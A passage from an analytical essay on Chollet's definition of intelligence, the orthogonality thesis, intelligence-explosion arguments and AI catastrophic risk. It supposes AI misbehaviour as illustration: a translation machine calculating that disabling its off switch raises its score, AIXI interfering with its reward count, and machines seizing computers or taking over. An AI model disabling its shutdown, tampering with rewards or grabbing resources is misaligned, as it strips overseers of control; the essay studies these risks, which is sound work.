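But the scoring function belongs to the task, and a system can learn a task for reasons unrelated to what the task rewards. Bostrom's sand-grain counter, for example, might arrive on Boracay without money. It might then learn bookkeeping to earn some, sailing to get from beach to beach, and enough local law to obtain permits. An evaluator would score it on accurate ledgers, safe voyages and successful permit applications. Someone who inferred its goals from these scoring functions would conclude that it valued bookkeeping, sailing and law for their own sake, and would not guess that its goal was to count sand.

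The sand-grain counter shows that it is a mistake to equate scoring functions with goals, as the argument does. It also shows that Chollet's limit on scope is less of a problem for the thesis than it seemed, because limiting the tasks to human ones doesn't limit a machine's final goals. The sand-grain counter could get an excellent score on a set of entirely human tasks, as long as its final goal gave it a reason to learn them. Most final goals would, because skills are useful for almost any goal, but a final goal of remaining ignorant would not.

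This argument is better, but it relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and on the intuition that someone can plan equally well for many different reasons. Chollet's definition contributes only a measure on which the sand-grain counter could score well.

Armstrong also has to get from instrumental goals to final ones. He observes that people seem to pursue a much wider variety of goals as means than for their own sake. For money, some employees will design weapons, organise the logistics of a genocide or write long, emotional press releases they don't agree with. He imagines a single program containing both a corporation and its employee, with money as an internal reward. The program as a whole pursues whatever the corporation can measure.

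Armstrong adds that an employee who was anything like a human would quickly absorb the corporation's goals, and the program would then no longer need the corporation. The employee might come to love the press releases, much as MacIntyre hoped his pupil would come to love chess. If artificial systems changed in this way, training on a task could turn its scoring function into a final goal. Experiments would have to show whether they do, since Chollet's formalism doesn't model the learner's motives.

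AIXI avoids this difficulty because Hutter defined it as an agent that maximises reward. Müller and Cannon agree with earlier writers that such agents cannot revise their reward functions. AIXI therefore illustrates how goals and intelligence could be separate, but it can't show that they would be separate in a mind with a different design. Even AIXI's final goal is arguably the reward itself and not what the designer meant to reward, so it might do best by interfering with how its reward is counted.

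### From possible to likely

Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't include good goals, but that leaves open whether a highly intelligent system could do without them. Things that can be defined separately may still be impossible to build separately. For example, a runner's speed is defined as distance divided by time, which doesn't include lungs, but nobody with bad lungs runs a fast marathon.

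The orthogonality thesis would also be false if there were large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by people could have. Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments work less well against this possibility than against convergence on a few goals.

The human brain offers some evidence that intelligence and motives can be separated. Gurevich quotes the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who attributes intelligence to the neocortex, the newest part of the brain, and fears and emotions to older parts. Hawkins concludes that we will have to "go out of our way to design in motivations" when we build intelligent machines. If he is right, a machine will not acquire human motives simply by becoming intelligent. But the older and newer parts of the brain are connected, as Gurevich notes, and people always have both. Even if someone has to add a machine's motives, the machine might work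 better with some motives than with others.

An April 2026 post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that beliefs and values can't be cleanly separated, because some of an agent's values depend on the concepts it uses to understand the world and shift as its understanding improves. For example, a man who wants above all to please his ancestors' ghosts will have to rethink that goal if he stops believing in ghosts. Following the philosopher Nick Land, the post also argues that this shift has a direction, and that drives such as self-preservation are more than means to arbitrary ends. Someone could accept all of this and still use Chollet's measure. The argument also gives little reason to hope that intelligence leads to kindness.

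Even if people can build intelligence and good goals separately, the two may still be correlated in the systems they train. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people defend a claim about what is possible and then draw much stronger conclusions about how likely hostile AI is. It attributes this in part to the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated". Suppose a company trains 50 strong systems and 50 weak ones, and 45 of the strong ones and 10 of the weak ones turn out to have good goals. All four combinations exist, so neither level of intelligence guarantees good or bad goals. Yet a strong system from this company has a 90 per cent chance of having good goals, compared with 20 per cent for a weak one.

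*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of roughly this kind and concludes too much from it. It finds that modern language models are highly aligned with humans and behave very differently from the machines in science fiction. It concludes that approaching general intelligence "naturally yields common sense", which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely and appears to challenge the orthogonality thesis. But developers train these models both to be capable and to behave in ways people approve of. The correlation in such models is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer trained only for capability, and it is irrelevant to whether a capable system with bad goals could exist.

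The argument also conflates inferring a goal with adopting it. In the scenario that *SciFi-Benchmark* describes, a machine converts the world into paperclips because it fails to recognise that its makers didn't intend this. Common sense would prevent that mistake, but it would not stop a machine that understood what its makers intended and wanted paperclips anyway.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goals, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. This is compatible with a strong correlation, since five of the company's 50 strong systems have bad goals. To estimate how many strong systems will have bad goals, we would need to know how developers train them and what the systems do when they are free to choose, and Chollet's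 definition does not include this information.

The definition also does not predict what happens to a system's goals as the system becomes more intelligent. Armstrong says he will not try to show that intelligence and final goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", and argues only about which agents can exist. He later suggested to Häggström that an agent's goal could be thought of as a point that moves whenever the agent revises the goal. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be a limited number of resting places, in which case designers would need to start a machine near a good one.

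## Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Two years before he published his definition, Chollet argued that machine intelligence would never suddenly race ahead of people. He was attacking an idea that goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. As Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now usually call this process recursive self-improvement.

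Chollet describes the idea in much the same way in an AI Podcast interview clip, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. Building a problem-solving AI is itself a problem, so the AI might solve it better than people can, and then keep improving its own algorithm. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, gives several reasons why this would not lead to an explosion. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" for the machine that would start the process, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He set out only to test Chollet's arguments, so even if all his replies succeed, they don't show that an explosion will happen.

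### No Free Lunch and the orderly world

The essay begins with the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet used again in 2019. According to the theorem, no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin three times and the first two tosses are heads. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, HHH and HHT are too, so any method of predicting the third toss will be right half the time.

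Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a method is good or bad only for particular problems. He wrote that human intelligence is specialised in "the problem of being human", just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. If he is right, the idea of a seed AI with general problem-solving ability is confused.

Yudkowsky quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called this use of the theorem "not a promising sign". The theorem treats every possible problem as equally likely, but the real world is much more orderly. For example, if a coin has come up heads a thousand times in a row, nobody sensible thinks tails is as likely as heads on the next toss.

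Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. It assumes that every possible bias is equally likely at first. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Suppose the coin comes up heads, heads, tails, heads:

| Tosses so far | Heads (M) | Tails (N) | Probability of heads next |
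|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| H H | 2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| H H T | 2 | 1 | 3/5 |
| H H T H | 3 | 1 | 4/6, or 2/3 |

After 73 heads in 100 tosses, the rule gives 74/102, or about 0.73. Someone who knew from the start that the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time would do better at first, but would soon lose most of that advantage. The rule would also work for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, while someone who always assumed 73 per cent would do terribly with that coin. If the coin is fair, the rule soon settles near one half and loses very little.

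Laplace's rule is therefore more general than a fixed guess of 73 per cent, and people are more general than Laplace's rule. If the sequence goes heads, tails, heads, tails, the rule keeps predicting about one half, while a person spots the pattern. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top of this scale. It is an idealised method that considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real computer could run it, but it shows that a predictor could count as more general than a human without succeeding in a world of pure chance.

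A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objected that if every mind counts as specialised, a self-improving AI is merely specialised in being a self-improving AI, which doesn't prevent it from becoming extremely capable.

These replies refute the essay's claim that the theorem rules out general intelligence in any useful sense. In 2019 Chollet defended a narrower view, that intelligence should be measured relative to a chosen scope of tasks. Choosing a scope doesn't limit how well a machine could do within it, and a human scope could include designing AI systems, since people do that.

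### Bodies, upbringing and Go

Chollet also argued in the essay that a mind can't become much more intelligent unless its body and surroundings change with it. He imagined putting a newborn human brain into an octopus at the bottom of the sea. The brain has built-in expectations about hands that grab and a mouth that sucks, so it might never learn to control eight limbs. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

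Yudkowsky thinks a human brain might well fail in an octopus's body, but he doubts this matters. People at a console could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did. He also distinguishes needing some experience from needing a lot of it. An AI that took three days to learn to use an octopus's body would depend on experience, but the delay would hardly matter.

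A LessWrong commenter replied that, by the reasoning of the conveyor belt comparison, nobody could speed up a computer by buying a faster processor unless they also bought a better keyboard and mouse. Which comparison is better depends on the job. A faster processor speeds up a weather forecast, but it doesn't speed up typing a letter, when the computer spends most of its time waiting for the typist. Similarly, an AI that thinks faster could shorten the search for a mathematical proof much more than a drug trial in which patients have to take the drug for two years.

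Chollet's evidence about upbringing comes from feral children, who grow up without human company and, he says, never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision does not develop well without light in childhood, because human ancestors always had light and selection did not favor brains that could develop without it. Children have always grown up among other people too. Feral children may therefore be evidence that human minds need culture, but not of how much an engineered mind would need.

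Yudkowsky's main example of a machine that needed very little human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. People learn Go from stronger players and from a huge record of past games, and no one person could reinvent all that knowledge. An earlier program, AlphaGo, started from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and after three days it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between Go and reasoning in general that would stop a future system from overtaking human science in the same way.

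AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that a mind can't outdo the culture that produced it, but it had an exact scoring function from the start, and much of science has nothing comparable. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can apply them instantly, so a program can play against itself an enormous number of times and get the correct result for every game. A program can't test a theory of what causes a disease this way.

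### Geniuses and civilizations

Chollet argued that if brains were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and would take over the world. He thought they plainly don't. Yudkowsky quotes Aaronson's entire reply as "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?"

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, on the blog Windows on Theory, is more sympathetic to Chollet on this point. He agrees that the people who changed history usually had more than intelligence to help them, and cites the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis as evidence that brilliance is not enough.

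Yudkowsky has a better reply than a list of geniuses. He argues that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the differences that are possible between minds. If an ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour each gene for its contribution to the ability. Complex abilities therefore tend to be shared by the whole species, and Einstein can't have had much mental machinery that other people lack. Comparing people with chimpanzees is a better way to see what a large difference in intelligence can do. It would be a mistake to infer that humans can't reach the Moon from the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket.

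Chollet could point out that humans living 10,000 years ago couldn't reach the Moon either. He wrote that even a person of great potential in those days would have grown up with one language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and few intellectual challenges. In his view, most human ability is stored in civilization, including its books, computers, mathematics and science, rather than in individual brains. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a better brain can eventually make an enormous difference, but not that it does so quickly.

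But an AI could use the same libraries and computers that people do, and the question is how much faster it could build on them. Chollet wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky tests this by imagining AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster in a simulated world with computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress in AI might become 50 times faster rather than a thousand, because the researchers would often have to wait for their computers. Barak likewise thinks that a simulated population, even of average people, would speed up scientific discovery if it were large and fast enough.

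If progress would become even twice as fast in the simulation, brains must be a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky's guess of a fifty-fold increase assumes that other bottlenecks would cancel out 95 per cent of the extra speed. That increase would still be dramatic, but these figures do not come from an experiment.

Chollet added that no single human could design an intelligence, because otherwise, "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred". One LessWrong commenter objected that this reasoning would prove that nobody could ever solve an unsolved problem. By 1902, for example, billions of people had lived and died without building an aeroplane that could carry a pilot under its own power. Chollet might answer, correctly, that the Wright brothers depended on engines and tools that other people had developed, but a machine could also depend on other people's work.

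In the essay, Chollet expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI "collectively over centuries". He thought such an AI would be no more able than one of us to create something greater than itself. Yudkowsky says this argument needs the further premise that no single agent can get much further alone on a problem civilization has already worked hard on. Deep Blue in chess and AlphaGo Zero in Go show that the premise isn't true of every problem. A defender of Chollet would have to explain why it is true of designing AI.

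Yudkowsky also cites a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Thousands of brains working together may achieve surprisingly little, and the same could be true of thousands of copies of an AI, though copies might share information far better than people do on a message board. In any case, a company that runs thousands of AI systems is not much like the lone inventor in Chollet's argument.

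### Feedback loops and bottlenecks

In another clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet says recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. But he argues that "no system exists in isolation", so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. The essay lists familiar examples of things that feed their own growth but haven't exploded: better manufacturing robots help make better robots, a larger empire can afford a larger army, and a richer investor has more money to invest.

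Yudkowsky replies that examples of slow feedback loops don't show that every loop is slow. A nuclear bomb is also a feedback loop. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and the process is over in a fraction of a second.

The essay goes further and claims that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor, following the equation

X(t + 1) = a · X(t), with a > 1

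An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year follows this equation with a = 1.03, and doubles in about 23 years. Yudkowsky cites the long-term growth of the world economy as a counterexample, and a LessWrong commenter adds population growth. These examples refute the claim as Chollet stated it, but they don't make an explosion likely, because exponential growth can be too slow to count as one.

Science is Chollet's main example, since he considers it the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. He argues that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and that scientific progress is therefore linear. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human bureaucracies, which a unified agent might avoid. Barak says that progress has instead been accelerating, because science produces better tools for doing science. For example, engineers use quantum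 physics to build computers, which physicists then use to run simulations.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count, since great discoveries in physics may come at a steady rate while calculations per second grow explosively. Chollet also wrote that computers had become only incrementally more useful since 1992, even though the numbers of programmers and transistors had grown exponentially. A LessWrong commenter replied that people tend to perceive each doubling as one equal step, so exponential improvement feels linear.

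Linear progress can also hide a contest between two opposing effects. Each advance gives researchers better tools, but it may also use up an easy idea and leave harder ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first advance in a field takes a year and that every advance makes the next one twice as hard:

| Effect of each advance on research capacity | Time for the second advance | Time for the third | Result |
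|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.5 | 16 months | 21 months | Progress slows |
| Doubles it | 12 months | 12 months | Progress is linear |
| Triples it | 8 months | 5 months | Progress accelerates |

In the last case, the times shrink so quickly that any number of further advances would fit within three years. In reality, something would soon stop this. Yudkowsky accepts that physics sets limits, such as the speed of light and the supply of atoms, but he thinks they are far too high to be reassuring.

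All three rows contain a feedback loop, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Chollet treats the history of science as evidence that the two effects roughly balance. That evidence comes from human researchers, who take decades to train and can't be copied. If AI could do the research, the money and computers it made available might increase research capacity much faster than a university can.

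The LessWrong commenter considers bottlenecks the only valid argument in the essay, and says the economist Robin Hanson had already made it. The philosopher David Thorstad reached a similar conclusion independently of Chollet's views on general intelligence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Chollet's position is strongest when it rests on this argument, which doesn't require the No Free Lunch theorem or the octopus.

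### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet has since made a different argument, based on his own definition of intelligence. In a post, he wrote, "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, rather than adding floors to a tower, because further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Towell, quotes and criticises the post.

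The ratio is essentially the one in the 2019 definition, of skill gained to information used. Suppose that the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and that two learners each start with 20 of those bits. The first learner gets the missing 80 bits from training and wastes nothing, so it uses 100 bits in total. The second has to repeat some lessons, so its training adds up to 100 bits and its total is 120. By Chollet's formula, the first learner scores 1.2 times as much as the second. If both have to find the same solution, the second learner can improve its score by only a fifth, because the first already wastes nothing.

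However, a third learner that needed 1,000 bits of training could improve its score about tenfold. How close human intelligence already is to optimal therefore depends on how much information people waste. Nobody can calculate that amount exactly, because the formula is uncomputable. The formula also doesn't cap efficiency at the human level, since a machine could learn human tasks from less information than people need.

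Towell accepts that people are close to the limit, which he identifies with Solomonoff induction. As evidence, he cites their scores of about 85 per cent on ARC, well above the AI scores he had in mind. AI systems have since passed that score on ARC-AGI-1, though probably after far more practice than any person has had. Even without those later results, the human scores would be weak evidence, because people could outscore every AI system and still be far from the limit.

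Towell objects, based on the No Free Lunch theorem, that efficiency can be close to the limit only for a particular range of problems. Humans evolved to follow a few companions or plan a few steps with a tool, so they may be nearly optimal at such things and poor at others. Chollet used the same theorem in 2017 to argue that there is no general intelligence, so he can hardly claim now that humans are near the limit for every kind of problem.

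Even if people are nearly as efficient as any learner could be, an AI might still learn much faster. If a person needs four years to learn a profession, an AI that used exactly the same information but worked a thousand times faster would need about a day and a half. Its developer could then make 10,000 copies, which would all know the profession immediately. Neither the speed nor the copying would raise the AI's score on Chollet's measure, because the formula leaves out computing time and the AI needed just as much information as the person.

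According to Towell, Chollet says that machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but that these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". People can write things down, for instance, or look them up in a database.

Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 facts but can't help its owner think about all of them together. He estimates that people can keep about seven items in mind at once. Seven items form 21 pairs, while 500 form 124,750, and some patterns may involve many more than two items. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how many of its parts affect one another, and people with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades without solving it.

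Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is an external tool, which people built and now use. This reply holds as long as people direct the research. But if a tool can choose the next experiment, run it and design a better version of itself, access to the tool doesn't give people all of its speed, because they may be the slowest part of the process.

An "intelligence explosion" could therefore mean a rapid rise either in learning efficiency or in what machines can do. Chollet's limit applies only to efficiency. Machines that learn no more efficiently than people could still transform science by working faster and in greater numbers. Chollet still needs his argument about bottlenecks to rule that out.

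### AI research by AI

Researchers now have some evidence about how strong the self-improvement loop is, most of it from companies with a stake in the answer. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and want governments to act.

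The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did the research without human help. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10 per cent improvement in AI leads to another a fifth as large, which leads to another a fifth as large again. The improvements shrink towards zero, and their total (10 + 2 + 0.4 and so on) is 12.5 per cent. If the loop were five times stronger, each improvement would lead to another of the same size, and the process would keep going.

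Naam still expects extremely fast progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The blogger who published his essay is undecided about an explosion and doubts the answer matters much in practice, since he expects AI to look "godlike" by 2040 either way.

According to Salvaggio, Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code, meaning code that had become part of its software. This need not make research five times faster, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent writing code and 40 running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, so the researchers finish a little more than twice as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the experiments would still take 40 days. They are a bottleneck of the kind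 Chollet describes, though AI might later shorten them too.

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of the overall effect at Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes its main finding that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, but "with substantial uncertainty".

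If the earlier pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI's help would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without it the pace would be 1.2, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. That is a large effect for a technology that Chollet thought would not change the loop qualitatively. But it is far from an explosion, and one estimate can't show whether the next doubling of the pace will come sooner, later or not at all.

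The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a few days before METR's report the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to make its technology sound powerful, though it can also face legal penalties for misleading investors.

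Other sceptics question the cause of the acceleration. *Iron Makes Iron* reports their objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. If most of the gain came from buying more chips, it would provide little evidence about whether AI can improve itself. It would also support Chollet's view that progress tends to need ever larger inputs. To separate the effect of AI help from that of computing power, researchers would have to compare teams that had the same computing budget, some with AI help and some without.

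METR's finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. Such criteria also helped AlphaGo Zero learn Go, and they help systems that practise on puzzles like ARC's. Part of a researcher's job is to decide which problems are worth solving and how to recognise a solution. The pace on well-specified tasks could double without speeding up that part of the job.

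## Chollet's reasons for doubting catastrophic risk from AI

Machines that improved slowly, without an intelligence explosion, might still become able to cause a catastrophe, and Chollet's argument about bottlenecks does not rule that out. He has a separate argument, which starts from his definition of intelligence. He made it in June 2024 on the Mindscape podcast, when the host, physicist Sean Carroll, guessed that Chollet would not think AI very likely to take over the world.

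Chollet agreed. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not exist and that nothing people had built would lead to it. He also said that people who expect AGI to end humanity misunderstand what intelligence is.

### An ability without goals

Chollet told Carroll that intelligence, as he defines it, is "just a pathfinding ability". People use it to achieve their goals, but it does not give a system any goals or values of its own. He had used a similar image to define intelligence in *Measures of Intelligence*, a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A skill is like one road, he said, and intelligence is like a company that can build a road between any two places. Such a company would still need a customer to tell it where to build.

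On this view, intelligence alone could not produce anything like Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that turns against humanity. Its builders would also have to give it:

- the ability to sense and act without people in between;
- a value system of its own;
- the ability to set its own goals, based on those values, with no human supervision.

Chollet said that a machine with all of these would start to be dangerous even before anyone made it intelligent. Without them, he considered intelligence "pretty much harmless", though not entirely, because people could use it for bad purposes. He compared it to an efficient source of energy, which can supply clean power or go into a bomb. He discussed AI safety again that November on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). MLST's show notes, *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), attribute the same view to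 him, that intelligence is a tool for turning information into useful models and that what matters is how people use it.

Later results have weakened Chollet's claim that AGI was nowhere in sight more than his claim about goals. In 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* what would change his mind about language models. Chollet wanted to see many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a task unlike anything in its training data. He doubted that a language model would score 80 per cent on ARC within a year, but OpenAI's o3 did so that December, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well even at ARC-AGI-3. Practice on similar tasks may explain part of these scores. Even so, anyone who doubts catastrophic risk today has to rely much more on the argument about goals than Chollet did in 2024.

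### Manipulation and the newsfeed

Chollet has worried about AI for years, mainly about what its owners might do with it. On his website, he summarizes his essay "What Worries Me About AI" (28 March 2018) as an argument that developers should not use AI to manipulate their users, but should give it to them as a tool for gaining more control over their own circumstances. In Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google*, he singles out Facebook as especially dangerous because its product was an opaque newsfeed and it had run large experiments in manipulating people's moods and opinions.

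In 2019, when Fridman, in *Keras, Deep Learning, and the Progress of AI*, asked about threats from AI, Chollet explained how such manipulation could work:

1. A platform observes a user's present state of mind.
2. It predicts how the user would react to different pieces of content.
3. It shows whichever piece will move the user in the direction its owner wants.
4. It repeats this continuously, for entire populations.

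The platform can also influence a user's opinions by choosing who sees their posts. It can strengthen a political opinion by showing the post to people who agree and will like it, or weaken the opinion by showing the post to opponents, whose attacks make the user think twice before posting anything similar.

So far this fits the view of intelligence as a tool, since a company or government supplies the aim. But Chollet then described harm that nobody had intended. Recommendation algorithms generally optimised for engagement, which includes clicks and emotional reactions. False stories often get more clicks than true ones because writers can make them as outrageous as they like, so an algorithm that maximises engagement will tend to spread them.

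Five years later, Chollet told Carroll that to create a danger, people would have to "engineer the danger very deliberately". His own newsfeed example counts against this. The algorithm had no values and did not choose its goal, yet it could damage public debate without its engineers intending it.

Chollet could reply that he was talking to Carroll about machines that threaten the human species, which newsfeeds don't do. He would then need to explain why a badly chosen goal could do moderate harm by accident but extreme harm only on purpose. His comparison with energy also leaves out accidents. In 1986 the operators of a reactor at Chernobyl lost control of it during a safety test, though nobody had tried to build a bomb.

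His view of the distant future also changed between the two interviews. When Fridman asked about existential threats in 2019, Chollet declined to make long-term predictions, saying that people could not yet see what dangers AI would pose in 50 or 100 years. He preferred to discuss present harms, such as algorithmic bias. By June 2024 he was willing to dismiss the idea that AGI would end humanity. But he also told Carroll that nobody knew what AGI would look like, which makes it hard to be confident that it will have no goals of its own.

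### How Chollet and Bostrom reach opposite conclusions

Chollet and Bostrom both separate intelligence from goals. Chollet infers that intelligence alone is harmless, while Bostrom infers that it offers no protection against bad goals. These conclusions are compatible, because an intelligent system does nothing without a goal, but greater intelligence doesn't make it less likely to pursue a harmful goal that someone gives it. How much to worry therefore depends on who will use such systems and what goals they will set.

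Chollet also draws a conclusion about machines from a concept of intelligence. His definition leaves out goals, but it does not establish whether the intelligent systems people build will lack them, for the same reason that it could not establish the orthogonality thesis. Developers might give every highly intelligent machine a goal because a machine with a goal is more useful. Each side therefore needs further premises about what people will build and how the machines will behave.

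| Question | Answer that favours Chollet | Answer that favours Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Will developers build machines that pursue goals with little supervision? | No, because they will see that it is a bad idea | Yes, because such machines are useful |
| Will people keep control of the goals? | Yes, they will be able to correct the goals or switch the machine off | Not reliably, especially if the machine is more capable than they are |
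| Do most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference? | No, or only weak ones for the tasks people will set | Yes, across a very wide range of goals |

The machine takeover Bostrom fears requires roughly all three answers in his column to be right, so Chollet needs only one of his own answers to be right to rule it out. But that answer has to hold for every developer and every sufficiently capable machine, because a single exception could be enough for a takeover.

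### Different goals, similar means

The last question in the table concerns instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that some means are useful for almost any final goal. Chollet's picture of intelligence as pathfinding helps illustrate this. Just as drivers heading for very different towns often use the same motorway, plans for very different goals often involve getting money, information, computers and time.

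Suppose an archive asks a machine to translate 1,000 old letters, and the machine's only goal is to translate as many of them as possible. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off halfway through. The machine could leave the switch alone or disable it:

| Plan | Expected number of letters translated |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | (0.9 × 1,000) + (0.1 × 500) = 950 |
| Disable the switch at no cost | 1,000 |
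| Disable the switch, losing time worth 100 letters | 900 |

The machine does better by disabling the switch whenever doing so loses it fewer than 50 letters. This is true even if it doesn't fear being off or enjoy being on. The same calculation applies to a machine whose goal is to catalogue paintings or count sand, and any of these machines might also do better by taking over a few more computers.

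A machine has good reason to leave the switch alone if finding out how to disable it would take a week, but not if it would take a second. Greater intelligence can therefore make a machine more dangerous without changing its goal. Chollet's claim that intelligence is harmless without a goal may be true, but it leaves open how much harm intelligence adds once a machine has a goal.

A modest goal may not help much. Bostrom points out that a machine asked to make just 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had made 32, if checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. It can help more to make the machine also care about stopping when the archive's staff tell it to. If it cares enough about that, disabling the switch would be a failure. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, so developers can try to build such exceptions.

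The archive supplied the machine's goal. The machine worked out only an intermediate step, as a player of ARC-AGI-3 does when deciding to find out what an unfamiliar key is for. It needed only one of the things Chollet says people would have to add to make a machine dangerous, the ability to act without people in between. It did not need its own value system or the freedom to choose its final goal.

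Chollet told Carroll that no existing machine is fully autonomous, because machines depend on people at least for electricity and maintenance. This dependence gives a machine a reason not to harm the people who run the power stations, but it would not stop the machine from doing serious damage before anyone cut the power. Computer viruses, for example, do damage while running on electricity that their victims pay for.

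### Would anyone want such machines?

Chollet told Carroll that building potentially very capable machines with goals of their own sounded like a bad idea, and asked why anyone would want to do it. When Carroll later asked whether there was an app that would answer his emails, Chollet said there probably was, but advised people not to let a language model make decisions or write emails for them. He thought it might help them write faster by fixing typos.

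This was cautious advice, but Carroll's question shows why many people won't follow it. Checking every step takes time, which users want to save. A company whose machine needs less supervision will have an advantage over its competitors. Chollet had told Fridman in 2019 that people were delegating more and more decisions to algorithms, with very little supervision.

Developers have since delegated much more. The companies that build language models now use them as agents that write and run code over long periods, and by Anthropic's account Claude writes most of the code the company merges. Chollet's own research has also turned to agents. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk at a research workshop, Chollet (2025) called for tests of how well AI systems infer rules and explore unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, also aims to test "goal-setting". Its designers still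 choose the win conditions, so this aim doesn't contradict his warning about autonomous goals. But it makes it harder to believe that developers will build only intelligence and leave out everything else an agent needs.

Goals might also appear without anyone deciding to add them. Chollet tends to assume that features of a mind have to be built in on purpose. He told Fridman that consciousness does not simply arise from intelligence, and that "if you've not implemented it explicitly, it is not there". Yet he also said that human and animal minds evolved to produce behaviour and that this is why people need emotions. Evolution selected creatures that survived and reproduced, and without implementing anything explicitly, it produced people who care about chess, religion and the happiness of strangers.

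Chollet also told Carroll that an open-ended search, such as a genetic algorithm, can produce inventions no human could anticipate. A genetic algorithm imitates evolution by generating many candidates, keeping the best and varying them. He suggested that combining language models with this kind of search might make the models inventive. A search that can produce unexpected inventions might also produce unexpected motives.

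However, evolution is weak evidence about what training will produce, because animals had to look after themselves for their whole lives and a program trained to solve grid puzzles does not have to. Chollet's example of intelligence without inner drives is science, which he regards as a superhuman problem-solving system with no emotions or consciousness. The example only partly supports his view, because scientists have both, and their curiosity and ambition keep science going.

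### Who controls the goals

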